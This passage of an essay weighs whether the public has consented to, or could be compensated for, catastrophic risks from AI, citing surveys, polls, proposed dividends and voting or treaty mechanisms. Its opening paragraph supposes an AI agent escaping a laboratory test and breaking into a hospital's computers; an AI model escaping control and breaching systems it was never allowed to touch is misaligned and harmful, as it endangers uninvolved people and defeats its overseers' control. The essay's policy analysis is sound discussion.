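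The contrast would be sharper if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a laboratory test and broke into a hospital's computers. The engineers running the test would have been paid and could have declined the work, while the hospital would have agreed to nothing and received nothing. If nobody died, ordinary ex post compensation would work reasonably well, because the laboratory could pay for the repairs and lost business afterwards. The chance that the hospital's patients might one day benefit from AI-designed drugs would not count as compensation.

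*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, but gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. They thought that under business-as-usual efforts to reduce the dangers, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths, so these are not all predictions of mass death.

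### What surveys have asked the public

Surveys could in principle show whether people accept the exchange, but most ask about benefits and risks separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, used four questions about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence. The study kept the two sets apart because someone can expect both great benefits and great dangers. Such a person's answers wouldn't show whether she favours or opposes the exchange.

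*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) came closer by asking people whether they accepted a particular risk and what trade-offs lay behind their answer. But it covered only the use of AI in legal disputes, and respondents rated the severity of the risks in the scenario at an average of 3.02 on a five-point scale. Accepting the risk of bad legal advice from an AI system does not mean accepting the risk of being killed by one.

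Older polls asked directly about extinction. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent agreed with the statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the same statement, and they continued to develop AI. People can agree that reducing a risk should be a priority and still choose to take that risk.

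A survey about the exchange itself would have to state the odds, the benefits, and what would happen if developers went more slowly. It might ask whether people would accept a 1 in 100 chance that everyone dies within ten years in return for double their income if that doesn't happen. The answers might depend heavily on the wording, as in the Swiss study, where support for a waste site fell by half when interviewers mentioned money. And if 60 per cent said yes, the other 40 per cent would still face the same chance of death.

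### Whether a vote could replace everyone's agreement

Nobody can get the individual consent of eight billion people. If AI development needed it, one person could stop everyone else from having cures they badly wanted. Supporters of a democratic solution can argue that societies settle many other questions about risk by majority vote, including whether to build nuclear power plants and how fast people may drive. The losing side can make its case before the vote and try to change the decision at the next election. On this view, a law that set safety standards for AI and shared out the profits could make the risk legitimate even if nobody had accepted a payment for it.

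This is a better argument than the claim that people have already been compensated, because it gives the people at risk a way to say no, which a payment can't do. It would work best if voters had real alternatives and honest information about the danger, much as Shrader-Frechette requires for workers. It would work less well for an irreversible decision, because a majority that changed its mind after a catastrophe couldn't undo it. Children and future generations would have no vote in any case.

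A more serious limit is that a vote in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of the people whom an American system could kill. They are in the same position as the residents of Ruidoso, who lived near the Mescalero store but had no say in it. An American majority can accept a risk on behalf of Americans who voted against it, but it's hard to see what would entitle it to do so for people in Kenya or Peru.

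Payments are also limited by national borders. Sanders's dividend would go only to people in America. Anthropic says its economic framework focuses on the United States because it is an American company, though it wants the principles to apply globally. O'Keefe and colleagues noted in 2020 that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, and saw the Windfall Clause as a way to spread the money more widely. If the $350 billion Sanders hopes to pay out each year went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $44 a year.

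But sharing the money would not give foreigners a vote. An international agreement could come closer to that if governments jointly set the conditions for building the most dangerous systems and each could refuse its approval. A single government could then block everyone, as a single household could with the waste dump. Majority rule among governments would again expose some countries to the risk against their will. Many governments also don't answer to their own voters, so their approval would be weak evidence that the people they rule had accepted the risk.
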